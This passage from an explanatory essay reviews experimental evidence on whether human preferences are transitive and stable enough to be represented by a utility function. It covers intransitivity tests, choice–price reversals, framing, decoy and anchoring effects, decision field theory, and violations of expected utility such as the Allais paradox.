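|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Each day's ranking is transitive, but the majority preferences across days form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in 1785, and it could also arise among one person's competing motives.

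Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore use a different test, the triangle inequality. In any one ranking of x, y and z, at most two of the statements "x is above y", "y is above z" and "z is above x" can be true. If every choice comes from some ranking, the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) + P(z,x) ≤ 2

The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2, so she satisfies the triangle inequalities, although she violates weak stochastic transitivity. A second adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 30 percent of the time. He satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but his probabilities add up to 2.1, which is more than any mixture of transitive rankings can produce. With up to five options, any set of choice probabilities that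 satisfies all the triangle inequalities can come from a mixture of transitive rankings.

### Testing the data again

Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70 percent of the time, c over e 60 percent and e over a 85 percent. As proportions, these add up to 2.15, which is above the limit of 2, but each comes from only 20 choices. If three of the 60 choices had gone the other way, the sum would have been within the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues found that chance could easily explain this participant's results. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin.

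In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky's original analysis had also used the wrong reference distribution for a hypothesis made up of inequalities. With the correct distribution, only one participant's violation of weak stochastic transitivity was statistically significant. A 2005 Bayesian analysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson again favoured Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out mixtures of transitive rankings.

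They also ran a new experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without selecting people who seemed likely to show cycles. The students chose 20 times between each pair of Tversky's gambles, with the prizes adjusted for inflation. They did the same with a second set of cash gambles with equal average payouts, and a third set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. The only significant violations of the triangle inequalities came from one student, in both cash sets. That makes 2 significant results in 54 tests, which is no more than a 5 percent rate of false alarms would produce.

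The researchers checked the power of their test by simulating choices from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that broke the inequalities, and the test detected 76.6 percent of them. Many of those random patterns were probably more extreme than the mild cycles that Tversky's rule would produce in someone who applied it unreliably, so the test may detect such cycles less often.

### Why the triangle inequality doesn't settle it

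Someone whose preferences are always cyclic can pass the test. Suppose a person prefers x to y, y to z and z to x on half of all days, and has the reverse preferences on the other half. They then choose each option in a pair half the time, so the three probabilities add up to only 1.5. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but argue that there is little reason to adopt one when a simpler, transitive model fits.

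A person with a single transitive ranking can also fail this test. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives an example based on work by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum. Someone always prefers x to y and y to z, but mistakenly chooses the worse option 5 percent of the time between x and y, 5 percent between y and z, and 25 percent between x and z. The probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x are then 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which add up to 2.15, the same total as for Tversky's participant. The example needs more mistakes between the best and worst options than between neighbouring ones, whereas people usually make fewer mistakes when one option is much better. But x and z might be harder to compare for another reason, such as a larger trade-off between the chance of winning and the size of the prize.

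Birnbaum's own models allow people to have different rankings at different times and to make mistakes. They assume a person's preferences stay fixed within a session, so if someone gives different answers to the same question in one session, at least one answer was a mistake. Researchers can use these disagreements to estimate how often people make mistakes on each pair of options, and then check whether preferences are still cyclic after accounting for those mistakes.

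Birnbaum (2010) also doubts Tversky's rule, reporting that few people's choices between gambles fit any lexicographic semiorder. That counts against one explanation of cycles, but people could have cyclic preferences for other reasons. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used lotteries that can form a circle, with each likelier to pay more than the next. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7, with each prize equally likely. If each lottery is drawn separately, A has a five in nine chance of paying more than B, B has the same chance of paying more than C, and C has the same chance of paying more than A. Anyone who always picks the lottery likelier to pay more will have cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern for lotteries of this kind, even after they considered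 transitive explanations. Birnbaum replied that a mixture of transitive rankings, combined with mistakes, could explain those choices.

### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors try to separate mistakes from preferences by measuring how long people take to choose. People usually decide faster and make fewer mistakes when one option is clearly better for them. Mistakes should therefore tend to be slow, so a cycle of fast choices is hard to dismiss as error.

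In their model, how strongly a person favours x over y varies from one trial to the next, and the person's underlying preference is the average. Choice frequencies don't always reveal this average. Someone might choose x 60 percent of the time by small margins and y 40 percent of the time by large ones, and so favour y on average. But large margins produce fast choices, so most of the fast choices would then be for y. The criterion for a preference for x is that, for every time limit t,

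P(x,y) · F(x,y)(t) ≥ P(y,x) · F(y,x)(t)

where F(x,y)(t) is the share of choices of x that the person made within time t. In words, whatever time limit we set, the person chose x within it at least as often as y. It follows that x wins by more than any given margin at least as often as y does, so the average can't favour y, however lopsided the noise is. The method was first developed in *Time will tell* (2018), by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, for people with transitive preferences.

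This test also works for the adviser whose ranking changes from day to day. If the strength of a preference is always the difference between two utilities, its average strength is the difference between their averages, and such differences can't form a cycle.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the criterion to two existing experiments, in which 60 and 30 people chose repeatedly between simple lotteries. One participant chose a 41 percent chance of $400 over a 38 percent chance of $425 on 65 percent of trials, and chose the $425 lottery over a 35 percent chance of $450 on 90 percent. But the same person chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one on 60 percent of trials. Response times supported all three preferences, so the researchers classed this as a genuine cycle.

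They could test a possible cycle only if response times revealed a preference for every pair in it. This was true of 21 percent of possible cycles in the first experiment and 54 percent in the second. Of the cycles they could test, an average of 19.2 percent per person were intransitive in the first experiment and 13.8 percent in the second. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* presents these figures as conclusive evidence of genuinely intransitive preferences. The economists have since reported the same conclusion from several datasets in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences and Behavioural Anomalies* (2026).

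The evidence is strong but not conclusive. The method assumes that a stronger preference speeds up a choice in the same way whichever option the person chooses. If people can read a prize faster than they can judge a probability, choices based on the prize might be fast for reasons unrelated to how much they like the gamble. The mathematical result also applies to a person's true choice probabilities, which the researchers had to estimate from 12 choices per pair in each condition of the first experiment and 20 per pair in the second. The researchers counted one participant as preferring a lottery chosen on 11 of 20 trials, a split that could easily reverse if the person repeated the experiment.

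### Does practice make choices more consistent?

If some cycles come from unfamiliarity with the task, they should become rarer with repetition. A laboratory experiment tested this with 308 people from Britain and Germany, who saw 15 sets of two, three or four lotteries, five times each, without feedback. They could avoid or delay choosing, at an expected cost. Significantly more of them chose in line with some ordinal utility function in their last 15 decisions than in their first 15, and the same was true of expected utility.

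About a quarter of the participants made choices that fitted an ordinal utility function throughout the experiment, and about a fifth made choices that fitted expected utility. Nearly half of these participants fitted only if the researchers allowed them to be indifferent between some options, so a test that treats every choice as a strict preference can greatly exaggerate inconsistency. People who became consistent during the experiment had higher cognitive ability than those who did not.

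The improvement suggests that some early inconsistencies were mistakes, or that people had not yet worked out what they wanted. But participants could also have settled on a simple rule and repeated it. Most participants' choices did not fit a utility function throughout, but a single slip in 75 decisions can be enough to break the fit, so this doesn't mean that most had cyclic preferences.

### How common are stable cycles?

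Some people seem to have stable cyclic preferences, but clear cases are uncommon even with gambles designed to produce them. The triangle inequality test found a stable cycle in only 1 of the 18 unselected students in Illinois. The percentages from response times look much higher, but they are shares of possible cycles, not of people, and they exclude every cycle with an unclear preference. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that the researchers confirmed about 4 percent of all possible cycles in the first experiment and 6 to 8 percent in the second. The true share could be higher, since some unclear cases may also be genuine cycles.

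The rate of cycles also depends on how the options are displayed. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that did find violations of transitivity using the method of Regenwetter and colleagues. Choices were much more often transitive when the display made it easier to combine each option's features into an overall judgment. Tversky had similarly predicted that people would judge options as wholes when they saw them one at a time. A single rate of cycles is therefore unlikely to hold for all decisions. Choices between lotteries also reveal little about considered moral judgments, where some philosophers have argued that cycles can survive reflection.

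The remaining disagreement is largely about why people change their answers. Regenwetter and colleagues attribute the changes to shifts between transitive rankings, Birnbaum allows for both shifting rankings and mistakes, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues look for an average preference despite random variation in the answers. Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right that preferences are transitive at every moment, a person with several rankings doesn't have one utility function over the options as the experimenters describe them. The adviser has a single utility function only if her outcomes include how far she has to walk.

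## Do preferences depend on how the question is asked?

A person whose choices never form a cycle may still lack a utility function, because their ranking of two options might reverse when the question changes. A utility function can represent someone only if they rank each pair of options the same way whether we ask them to choose or to name a price, and however we word the options. Psychologists have tested this by changing the question while keeping the options fixed.

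### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In the classic experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets with similar average payoffs (*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, 1971). In one pair, the "P bet" had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the "$ bet" had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The students chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price they would accept for each.

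The students chose the P bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73 percent) put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. Careless answers probably wouldn't produce such a lopsided pattern. Indifference doesn't explain it either, since the students rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't.

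Those bets were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment with real money at a casino in Las Vegas. Their 44 players included seven Las Vegas dealers. After choosing between bets and playing them, each player named a selling price for every bet, and a roulette wheel generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet for the offered amount. Otherwise, the player had to play it. Players do best under this rule by naming what each bet is worth to them, because a higher price may leave them with a bet they would rather have sold, and a lower price may make them sell for less than the bet is worth to them.

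The players chose the P bet in 229 pairs of favourable bets, and in 81 percent of those cases they priced the $ bet higher. When they chose the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 10 percent of the time.

Players who enjoy gambling might ask high prices just to keep their bets. To check this, Lichtenstein and Slovic included mirror-image bets that lost money on average, which players could pay to avoid. With these bets, enjoying gambling would make the predicted reversal less likely, but when players chose the $ bet, they still priced the P bet higher 76 percent of the time. This result is a little less certain because the analysis left out 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly those where the player gave one bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

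Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little for the bet's other features. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Another of their 1971 experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. More people bid higher for the $ bet when its prize was larger relative to the P bet's, but the relative size of the prize had almost no effect on which bet they chose. The amounts they could lose affected their choices but not their bids.

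Many economists doubted that preference reversals would survive proper incentives. David Grether and Charles Plott wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They used real payments and stricter controls, but the reversals persisted.

Similar reversals occur in moral judgments. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) reports three studies, with 500 participants in total, that used pairs of treatments. In each pair, one treatment was more effective and the other was better for patients' quality of life. People gave effectiveness more priority when they filled in a missing number to make the two treatments equal (a matching task) than when they chose between the treatments or rated them.

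### Why a reversal need not be a cycle

Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but values the P bet at £9 and the $ bet at £18. If pricing and choosing reveal the same ranking, an assumption economists call procedure invariance, then this person prefers the $ bet to £10, £10 to the P bet, and the P bet to the $ bet, which is a cycle. But the person made only the last of these choices, and we inferred the other two from the prices. Braga (2003) points out in *Preference Reversal* that such reversals seem to require a failure of either transitivity or procedure invariance.

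One way to find out which has failed is to ask for the missing choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, did this by adding a sure sum that lay between a person's two prices. In our example, the sure sum could be £10:

| $ bet or £10? | P bet or £10? | Explanation of the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| $ bet | £10 | The choices form a cycle |
| £10 | £10 | The price of the $ bet was too high |
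| $ bet | P bet | The price of the P bet was too low |
| £10 | P bet | Both prices were wrong |

"Too high" and "too low" mean relative to the person's choices. Tversky and colleagues found that most reversals came from overpricing the $ bet, and that cycles accounted for perhaps 5 to 10 percent. They concluded that people give payoffs more weight when pricing bets than when choosing between them, because a price and a payoff are both amounts of money.

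In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) raise two problems with this diagnosis. The participants' payment depended only on which bet they had priced higher, so they had no reason to get the amounts right. And a few preset sums can miss a cycle that occurs only within a narrow range of money. Loomes and Pogrebna therefore asked 184 people to choose repeatedly between a 25 percent chance of £50, an 80 percent chance of £12, and sure sums from £4 to £11. The sum at which a person tended to switch from a bet to the money gave that bet's value from choices alone. The same people also stated a value for each bet four times, using a slider that always started at zero. The instructions did not mention buying or selling.

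The values inferred from choices conflicted with people's choices between the two bets in only 13 of 184 cases, 12 of them in the usual direction. The values people stated directly produced 117 reversals in the usual direction and one in the other. The average value of the $ bet was £6.55 when inferred from choices and £18.32 when stated on the slider. For the P bet, the averages were £8.18 and £8.87. Eighty-five people typically stated that the $ bet was worth more than £12, the most the P bet could pay, but chose the P bet all eight times.

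So most of these reversals show that people's choices and prices don't follow a single ranking, rather than that their choices form cycles. This fits the evidence that stable cycles are uncommon. Each kind of answer was fairly orderly by itself. People who gave high values to one $ bet tended to give high values to another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between the value people stated for a $ bet and the value inferred from their choices about the same bet was only 0.17. We could fit one utility function to a person's choices and another to their prices, but neither would predict the other kind of answer well. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which answers express people's true preferences.

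### Lives saved and lives lost

Changing a few words can also reverse preferences when the task stays the same. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain option, although 400 deaths out of 600 also leaves 200 survivors.

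If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording. No utility function can represent such a student's answers to both questions. Those answers violate description invariance, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when only their wording changes.

Kahneman and Tversky (1984) attribute such effects to an S-shaped value function that curves differently for gains and losses. When outcomes are described as people "saved", people compare them with everyone dying, so they see gains and tend to be cautious. When the description says how many will "die", they compare the outcomes with nobody dying, so they see losses and will often gamble to avoid them.

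The effect has replicated well, but it is smaller than the first study suggested. Klein and colleagues repeated the problem in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people for the Many Labs project in 2014. They found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 in the original. An effect of 0.6 would mean, for example, that 63 percent of one group and 37 percent of the other chose the certain option. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers found a small to moderate average effect across many kinds of framing, with large differences between research designs.

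Some psychologists argue that the two descriptions are not equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. David Mandel reported in 2014 that many people did read it that way, and that the effect disappeared when the options specified "exactly" 200 or 400 people. But the effect remained when Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson ran their own experiments with "exactly". The "at least" reading may explain some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

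The choice between two wordings can also convey information, even when their literal meaning is the same. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that people are more likely to call a glass "half full" if it was empty before and "half empty" if it was full, and that listeners infer the glass's earlier state from the wording. Similarly, a doctor who describes an operation by its survival rate may be hinting that she recommends it. A patient whose preference changes in response to that hint needn't be incoherent, because he has learned something. This argument is strongest when the speaker chose the words for a reason, and weaker when the same person sees both versions, recognises that they describe the same facts, and still leans towards different choices.

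### Adding an option that few people want

A third option can change the choice between the other two even if hardly anyone picks it. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a hotel rated 9 out of 10 for £120 a night and one rated 7 for £80. A booking site then adds a hotel rated 7 for £95. The new hotel is worse than the £80 one because it has the same rating and a higher price, but it is not clearly worse than the £120 one because it is cheaper. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto tested decoys like this with students, who chose among cars, restaurants, beers and other products. Adding a decoy increased the share who chose the similar but better option by about nine percentage points on average.

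This breaks a condition called regularity, which says that adding an option can't make an existing option more popular. Anyone with a fixed ranking who picks the £80 hotel from all three ranks it above the £120 hotel, so they would also pick it from those two. Regularity also holds if people's rankings change from day to day, as long as the decoy doesn't cause the changes. So mixtures of transitive rankings, which can explain some apparent cycles, can't explain the decoy effect. The preference between the two original hotels seems to depend on which other hotels are available.

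The decoy effect is much less reliable than reversals between choosing and pricing. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported 38 studies in 2014 and found that the effect mostly occurred when the options were lists of numbers. It usually disappeared when people saw pictures of the products or tried them. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, but only 11 gave a reliable result. In 2021, Trendl, Stewart and Mullett tested choices between real films and found evidence that there was no effect.

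Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy can work only if people notice that it is worse than one of the other two options and don't already strongly prefer either of them. This is hard to notice in photographs, and people often already have strong preferences between familiar products. The reply is reasonable, but it means that decoys show only that some preferences depend on which options are offered, mainly when people compare unfamiliar products using a table of numbers.

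A decoy may also carry information. A traveller who knows little about local hotels might take two hotels rated 7 as a sign that 7 is a normal rating there. This explanation is less plausible when participants know that an experimenter made up the options.

### Arbitrary starting points and orderly prices

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. The students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 among the 20% with the lowest digits.

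The students' prices for related products were still in a sensible order. More than 95 percent offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lower-rated one. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. The first price is arbitrary, but people then set other prices relative to it.

The students here have no fixed ranking of goods against money, though their comparisons between products might be perfectly stable. If a student would have paid $50 for the keyboard with one number and $20 with another, then whether they prefer it to $30 depends on the number. In a budget experiment, a person's choices in one session could satisfy GARP even if an arbitrary first answer had shaped all the later ones. So even if a utility function fits those choices, they don't show that the person already had it when the session began.

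Attempts to repeat these experiments have given mixed results. In a 2014 paper, Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List described their attempt to replicate a related experiment, in which Ariely and his colleagues asked people how much money they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. They found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis had earlier found very weak effects for everyday products and none for lotteries. In 2021, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides published a meta-analysis of 53 studies and found a moderate effect overall, but results varied between study designs.

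A number's effect on valuations seems to depend on whether people might take it seriously. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof asked participants whether they would sell a bottle of wine for an obviously random price, and found no effect in a large sample. A buyer may be right to pay attention to a number that could hint at what a product normally costs. The evidence suggests that uncertain valuations can move, but not that any number will reliably raise or lower them by a factor of three.

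### Can people discover what they prefer?

Charles Plott, who had failed to make reversals disappear in 1979, later argued that such effects reflect inexperience. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but don't fully know them at first. Their answers in an unfamiliar task start out impulsive and become more consistent as they practise, see the consequences and have a reason to care.

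The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because one owns it. In 1989, Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, and offered each group a swap. About nine in ten kept what they had, whichever item it was. When a third group could choose either item, 56 percent took the mug. Ownership therefore seems to change how people rank the mug and the chocolate, even though all three groups chose between the same two items. John List tested how trading experience influences this effect at a sports card show.

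List gave visitors one of two pieces of memorabilia at random and offered to exchange it for the other. About half of the visitors should have received the item they liked less, so without an endowment effect about half should have traded. About 45 percent of professional dealers traded, but only about 23 percent of ordinary collectors did. Collectors who traded more often outside the experiment behaved more like dealers.

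People who are less attached to their belongings may be more likely to become dealers, so this comparison can't show that experience caused the difference. List later gave randomly chosen collectors a reason to trade more, and found that the extra experience reduced their endowment effect. This is good evidence that practice can reduce one kind of inconsistency.

Laboratory results are less clear. Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that buyers and sellers of mugs stated similar prices after training and practice. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden used similar procedures in 2011 and still found that sellers of lotteries asked for more than buyers would pay.

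Reversals between choosing and pricing can also become less common in markets. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested incentives, repetition and feedback in market and non-market settings, and Collins and James (2015) credit these factors with reducing reversals. But people might become more consistent without learning more about their own preferences. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found that bidders in repeated auctions moved towards the previous market price, which reflected what others would pay but not how much the bidders themselves liked the item. Similarly, when Ariely and his colleagues ran repeated auctions for the unpleasant noise, bids within each group became more alike, but groups with high starting points continued to ask for more than groups with low ones.

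If practice uncovers a ranking that was already there, people should reach the same preferences wherever they start. The auction results suggest that they don't always. But List's dealers had stopped giving ownership extra weight, as we would expect if they had learned to ignore an irrelevant feature. So practice can make preferences more consistent, but greater consistency doesn't by itself show that people have found what they preferred all along.

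### Preferences built while answering

Slovic and Lichtenstein instead argue from these effects that people often construct a preference while answering a question, rather than looking it up in a stored ranking. Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler explained the idea with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. On this account, people are like the third umpire when a question requires an unfamiliar trade-off.

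On this account, people can still want particular things. In all of these experiments, they cared about winning more money, having a better chance of winning or saving more lives. But they may not have a fixed rate for trading one of these against another. Asking for a price draws attention to money, a description draws attention to gains or to losses, and a decoy makes one comparison easy. When one option is better in every respect, people don't have to make a trade-off, and they usually choose it if they notice that it's better.

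Critics can object that the account could explain any result after the fact. To be testable, it has to predict which features of a question will change an answer, and in which direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this for preference reversals. They predicted that people would price the $ bet too high, and that unfavourable bets would produce the opposite pattern. The account also predicts weaker effects for familiar decisions, but so does the discovered preference hypothesis. To distinguish the two, researchers can test whether different questions, or different histories of practice, lead similar people to different but equally stable preferences.

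### A mechanism: decision field theory

Decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed in 1993, describes how a person might form a preference over time. The person's attention moves between each option's possible consequences, or in later versions between attributes such as price and quality. At each moment, whatever the person is attending to favours one option or the other. These momentary advantages add up, and the person chooses when the total reaches a threshold. An online essay, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, presents the theory as a series of additions to expected utility theory.

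For a choice between options A and B, we can write a simple version as

S(t + 1) = (1 − d) · S(t) + v(t + 1)

where S is the running total, v is A's advantage over B on the feature that currently has the person's attention, and d is the rate at which earlier considerations fade. If v favours B, it is negative. The person chooses A when S reaches some threshold θ, and B when it reaches −θ.

Suppose someone is choosing between a cheap flat and a spacious one. At each step, attending to rent adds 1 to the total and attending to space subtracts 1. The person attends to rent 60 percent of the time, and earlier steps don't fade from the total. With a threshold of 1, they choose after one step, so they pick the cheap flat 60 percent of the time. With a threshold of 3, they pick it 77 percent of the time, after about eight steps on average, and with a threshold of 5, 88 percent of the time, after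 about 19. The theory explains why the same person may choose differently on different occasions, and why more thought can make their choices more consistent.

The theory also allows the total to start closer to one option. If the person already lives in the spacious flat and the total begins at −1, the chance of choosing the cheap one falls from 77 to 61 percent with a threshold of 3, but only from 88 to 82 percent with a threshold of 5. Habit should therefore matter most in quick decisions. In the theory, consequences also attract more attention as a person gets closer to acting, and this increase is steeper for bad consequences than for good ones. A plan that seemed attractive well in advance may therefore look worse at the last moment, and the person may hesitate.

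If people divide their attention the same way every time, the theory's predictions are much like those of a utility function with random choice. They usually choose the flat with the higher average advantage. But if the wording of an advert reduces attention to rent from 60 to 40 percent, the person with a threshold of 3 will choose the cheap flat only 23 percent of the time, although they care about rent and space exactly as much as before. The same values can therefore produce opposite preferences. A later version of the theory also covers decoys. In it, similar options compete with each other, and an option becomes more attractive when compared with a similar one that is obviously worse.

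*Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, an eye-tracking study, provides some direct evidence that attention plays a role in reversals between choosing and pricing. But that is not evidence for this particular mechanism, and the attempt to extend decision field theory to prices has had problems.

In 2005 Joseph Johnson and Busemeyer proposed that people price a bet by comparing it with one sum of money after another, starting perhaps halfway between its best and worst payoffs. They adjust the sum until they can't tell whether they prefer it to the bet, and tend to stop too early. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, the halfway point was £25 for the $ bet and £6 for the P bet, so the model predicts that people will overprice the $ bet and underprice the P bet. In fact they overpriced both, which the model could explain if people started from the top prize instead. It is harder for the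 model to explain why the prices people stated were only weakly correlated with the values implied by their choices (0.17 for the $ bet and 0.31 for the P bet). If pricing is a series of choices, the people whose choices put the highest value on a bet should also state the highest prices for it. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that choosing and pricing probably rely on different mental processes.

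## Do people treat risk as expected utility requires?

A person can have an ordinal utility function without having an expected utility function. Only the second requires the independence axiom, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, should not change which one a person prefers. Budget choices show that people can satisfy the requirements for an ordinal utility function but not those for expected utility. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) reanalysed three experiments with over 1,000 participants each, including the Dutch one. Even among participants with a CCEI close to 1, some made choices that fitted expected utility well, while others made choices that fitted it badly.

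### The common ratio problem

The best-known tests of independence need only two questions. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to imagine these choices, in Israeli pounds, when 3,000 was roughly a family's monthly income:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: 3,000 for certain | B: 80 percent chance of 4,000 |
| Second choice | C: 25 percent chance of 3,000 | D: 20 percent chance of 4,000 |

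In the first choice 80 percent took A, and in the second 65 percent took D. At least 45 percent must therefore have taken both A and D, and no expected utility function allows that. If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, the preference for A over B means that

u(3,000) > 0.8 · u(4,000)

The preference for D over C means that

0.2 · u(4,000) > 0.25 · u(3,000)

Multiplying both sides of the second line by 4 gives 0.8 · u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first. Caution can't explain the pattern, because the contradiction holds whatever utilities the person assigns to the two prizes.

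The second choice is the first one with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, which is why economists call the pattern the common ratio effect. C amounts to a 25 percent chance of getting A, and D to a 25 percent chance of getting B. Kahneman and Tversky also presented the second choice this way, as a game with two stages. Players had a 75 percent chance of leaving with nothing and a 25 percent chance of reaching the second stage, where they would receive either A or B, whichever they had picked before the game began. The overall chances were the same as for C and D, but 78 percent of 141 people now picked the 3,000. So some of those who chose A and D may accept independence when they can see that it applies, but violate the theory's other assumption, that a lottery over lotteries is equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances.

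The French economist Maurice Allais had invented the problem in 1953, with larger prizes. He suggested that a person could reasonably prefer 100 million francs for certain to a 98 percent chance of 500 million, yet prefer a 0.98 percent chance of 500 million to a 1 percent chance of 100 million. His other example is usually called the Allais paradox. In its dollar version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million.

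Many people choose the sure $1 million in the first problem and the 10 percent chance of $5 million in the second. The first choice implies that 0.11 · u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 · u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse. The problems differ only in that both options in the first include an 89 percent chance of $1 million, which the second replaces with an 89 percent chance of nothing. One defence of these choices is that winning nothing is a worse outcome after turning down a certain million, because of the disappointment.

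### Ranking gambles without independence

Kahneman and Tversky explained such choices with prospect theory, which makes two changes to expected utility. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they already have, and they multiply each value by a decision weight that differs from the probability. A gamble that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has the value

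V = w(p) · v(x)

In 1992 they proposed v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses, so that a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain. Their weighting function was

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains. It inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. Falling from certainty to 80 percent costs a gamble 39 percent of its weight, but falling from 25 to 20 percent, the same fall in proportion, costs only about 10 percent. For the common ratio problem, the formulas give:

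| Option | Weight | Value of prize | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| B | 0.61 | 1,478 | 898 |
| C | 0.29 | 1,148 | 334 |
| D | 0.26 | 1,478 | 386 |

This person takes A and then D, which violates independence, but still ranks the four gambles consistently: A, B, D, C. V gives every gamble one number, so the ranking is complete and transitive, and V is itself an ordinal utility function over gambles. The person lacks only a set of utilities for the prizes whose probability-weighted average gives the same ranking. The common ratio effect is therefore evidence against expected utility but not, by itself, against having a utility function. This holds as long as the reference point stays fixed. If new wording turns gains into losses, as in the disease problem, the ranking can change.

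Weighting each probability separately causes trouble when a gamble has several prizes. An even chance has a weight of 0.42, so for someone who values money in proportion to its amount, a gamble with an even chance of $100 or $101 would be worth 0.42 × 100 + 0.42 × 101, or about $84. The person would rather have $100 for certain, although the gamble can't pay less. The economist John Quiggin avoided this in the early 1980s with rank-dependent utility, which applies the weights to the chance of doing at least as well as a given prize. With prizes ordered from best (x₁) to worst (xₙ), the value of a gamble is

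V = Σ [w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)] · u(xᵢ)

The weights now add up to 1. The $101 gets a weight of 0.42, the $100 gets the remaining 0.58, and the gamble is worth slightly more than $100, as it should be. Kahneman and Tversky adopted this method in 1992, applying it separately to gains and losses.

In the Allais paradox, the 99 percent chance of winning at least $1 million has a weight of 0.91, so the 1 percent chance of nothing gets a weight of almost 0.09. A person with these weights takes the sure million if $5 million is less than about 1.47 times as good as $1 million, and takes the 10 percent chance of $5 million if it is more than about 1.05 times as good. A person whose ratio is between those figures makes both of the choices Allais had in mind. Expected utility puts both cut-offs at 1.1, so there is no range in which a person would make both choices. But the value function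 from 1992 makes $5 million about 4.1 times as good as $1 million, so the theory explains the paradox only if the value people place on money levels off much faster than that for sums this large.

### Can noise produce the effect?

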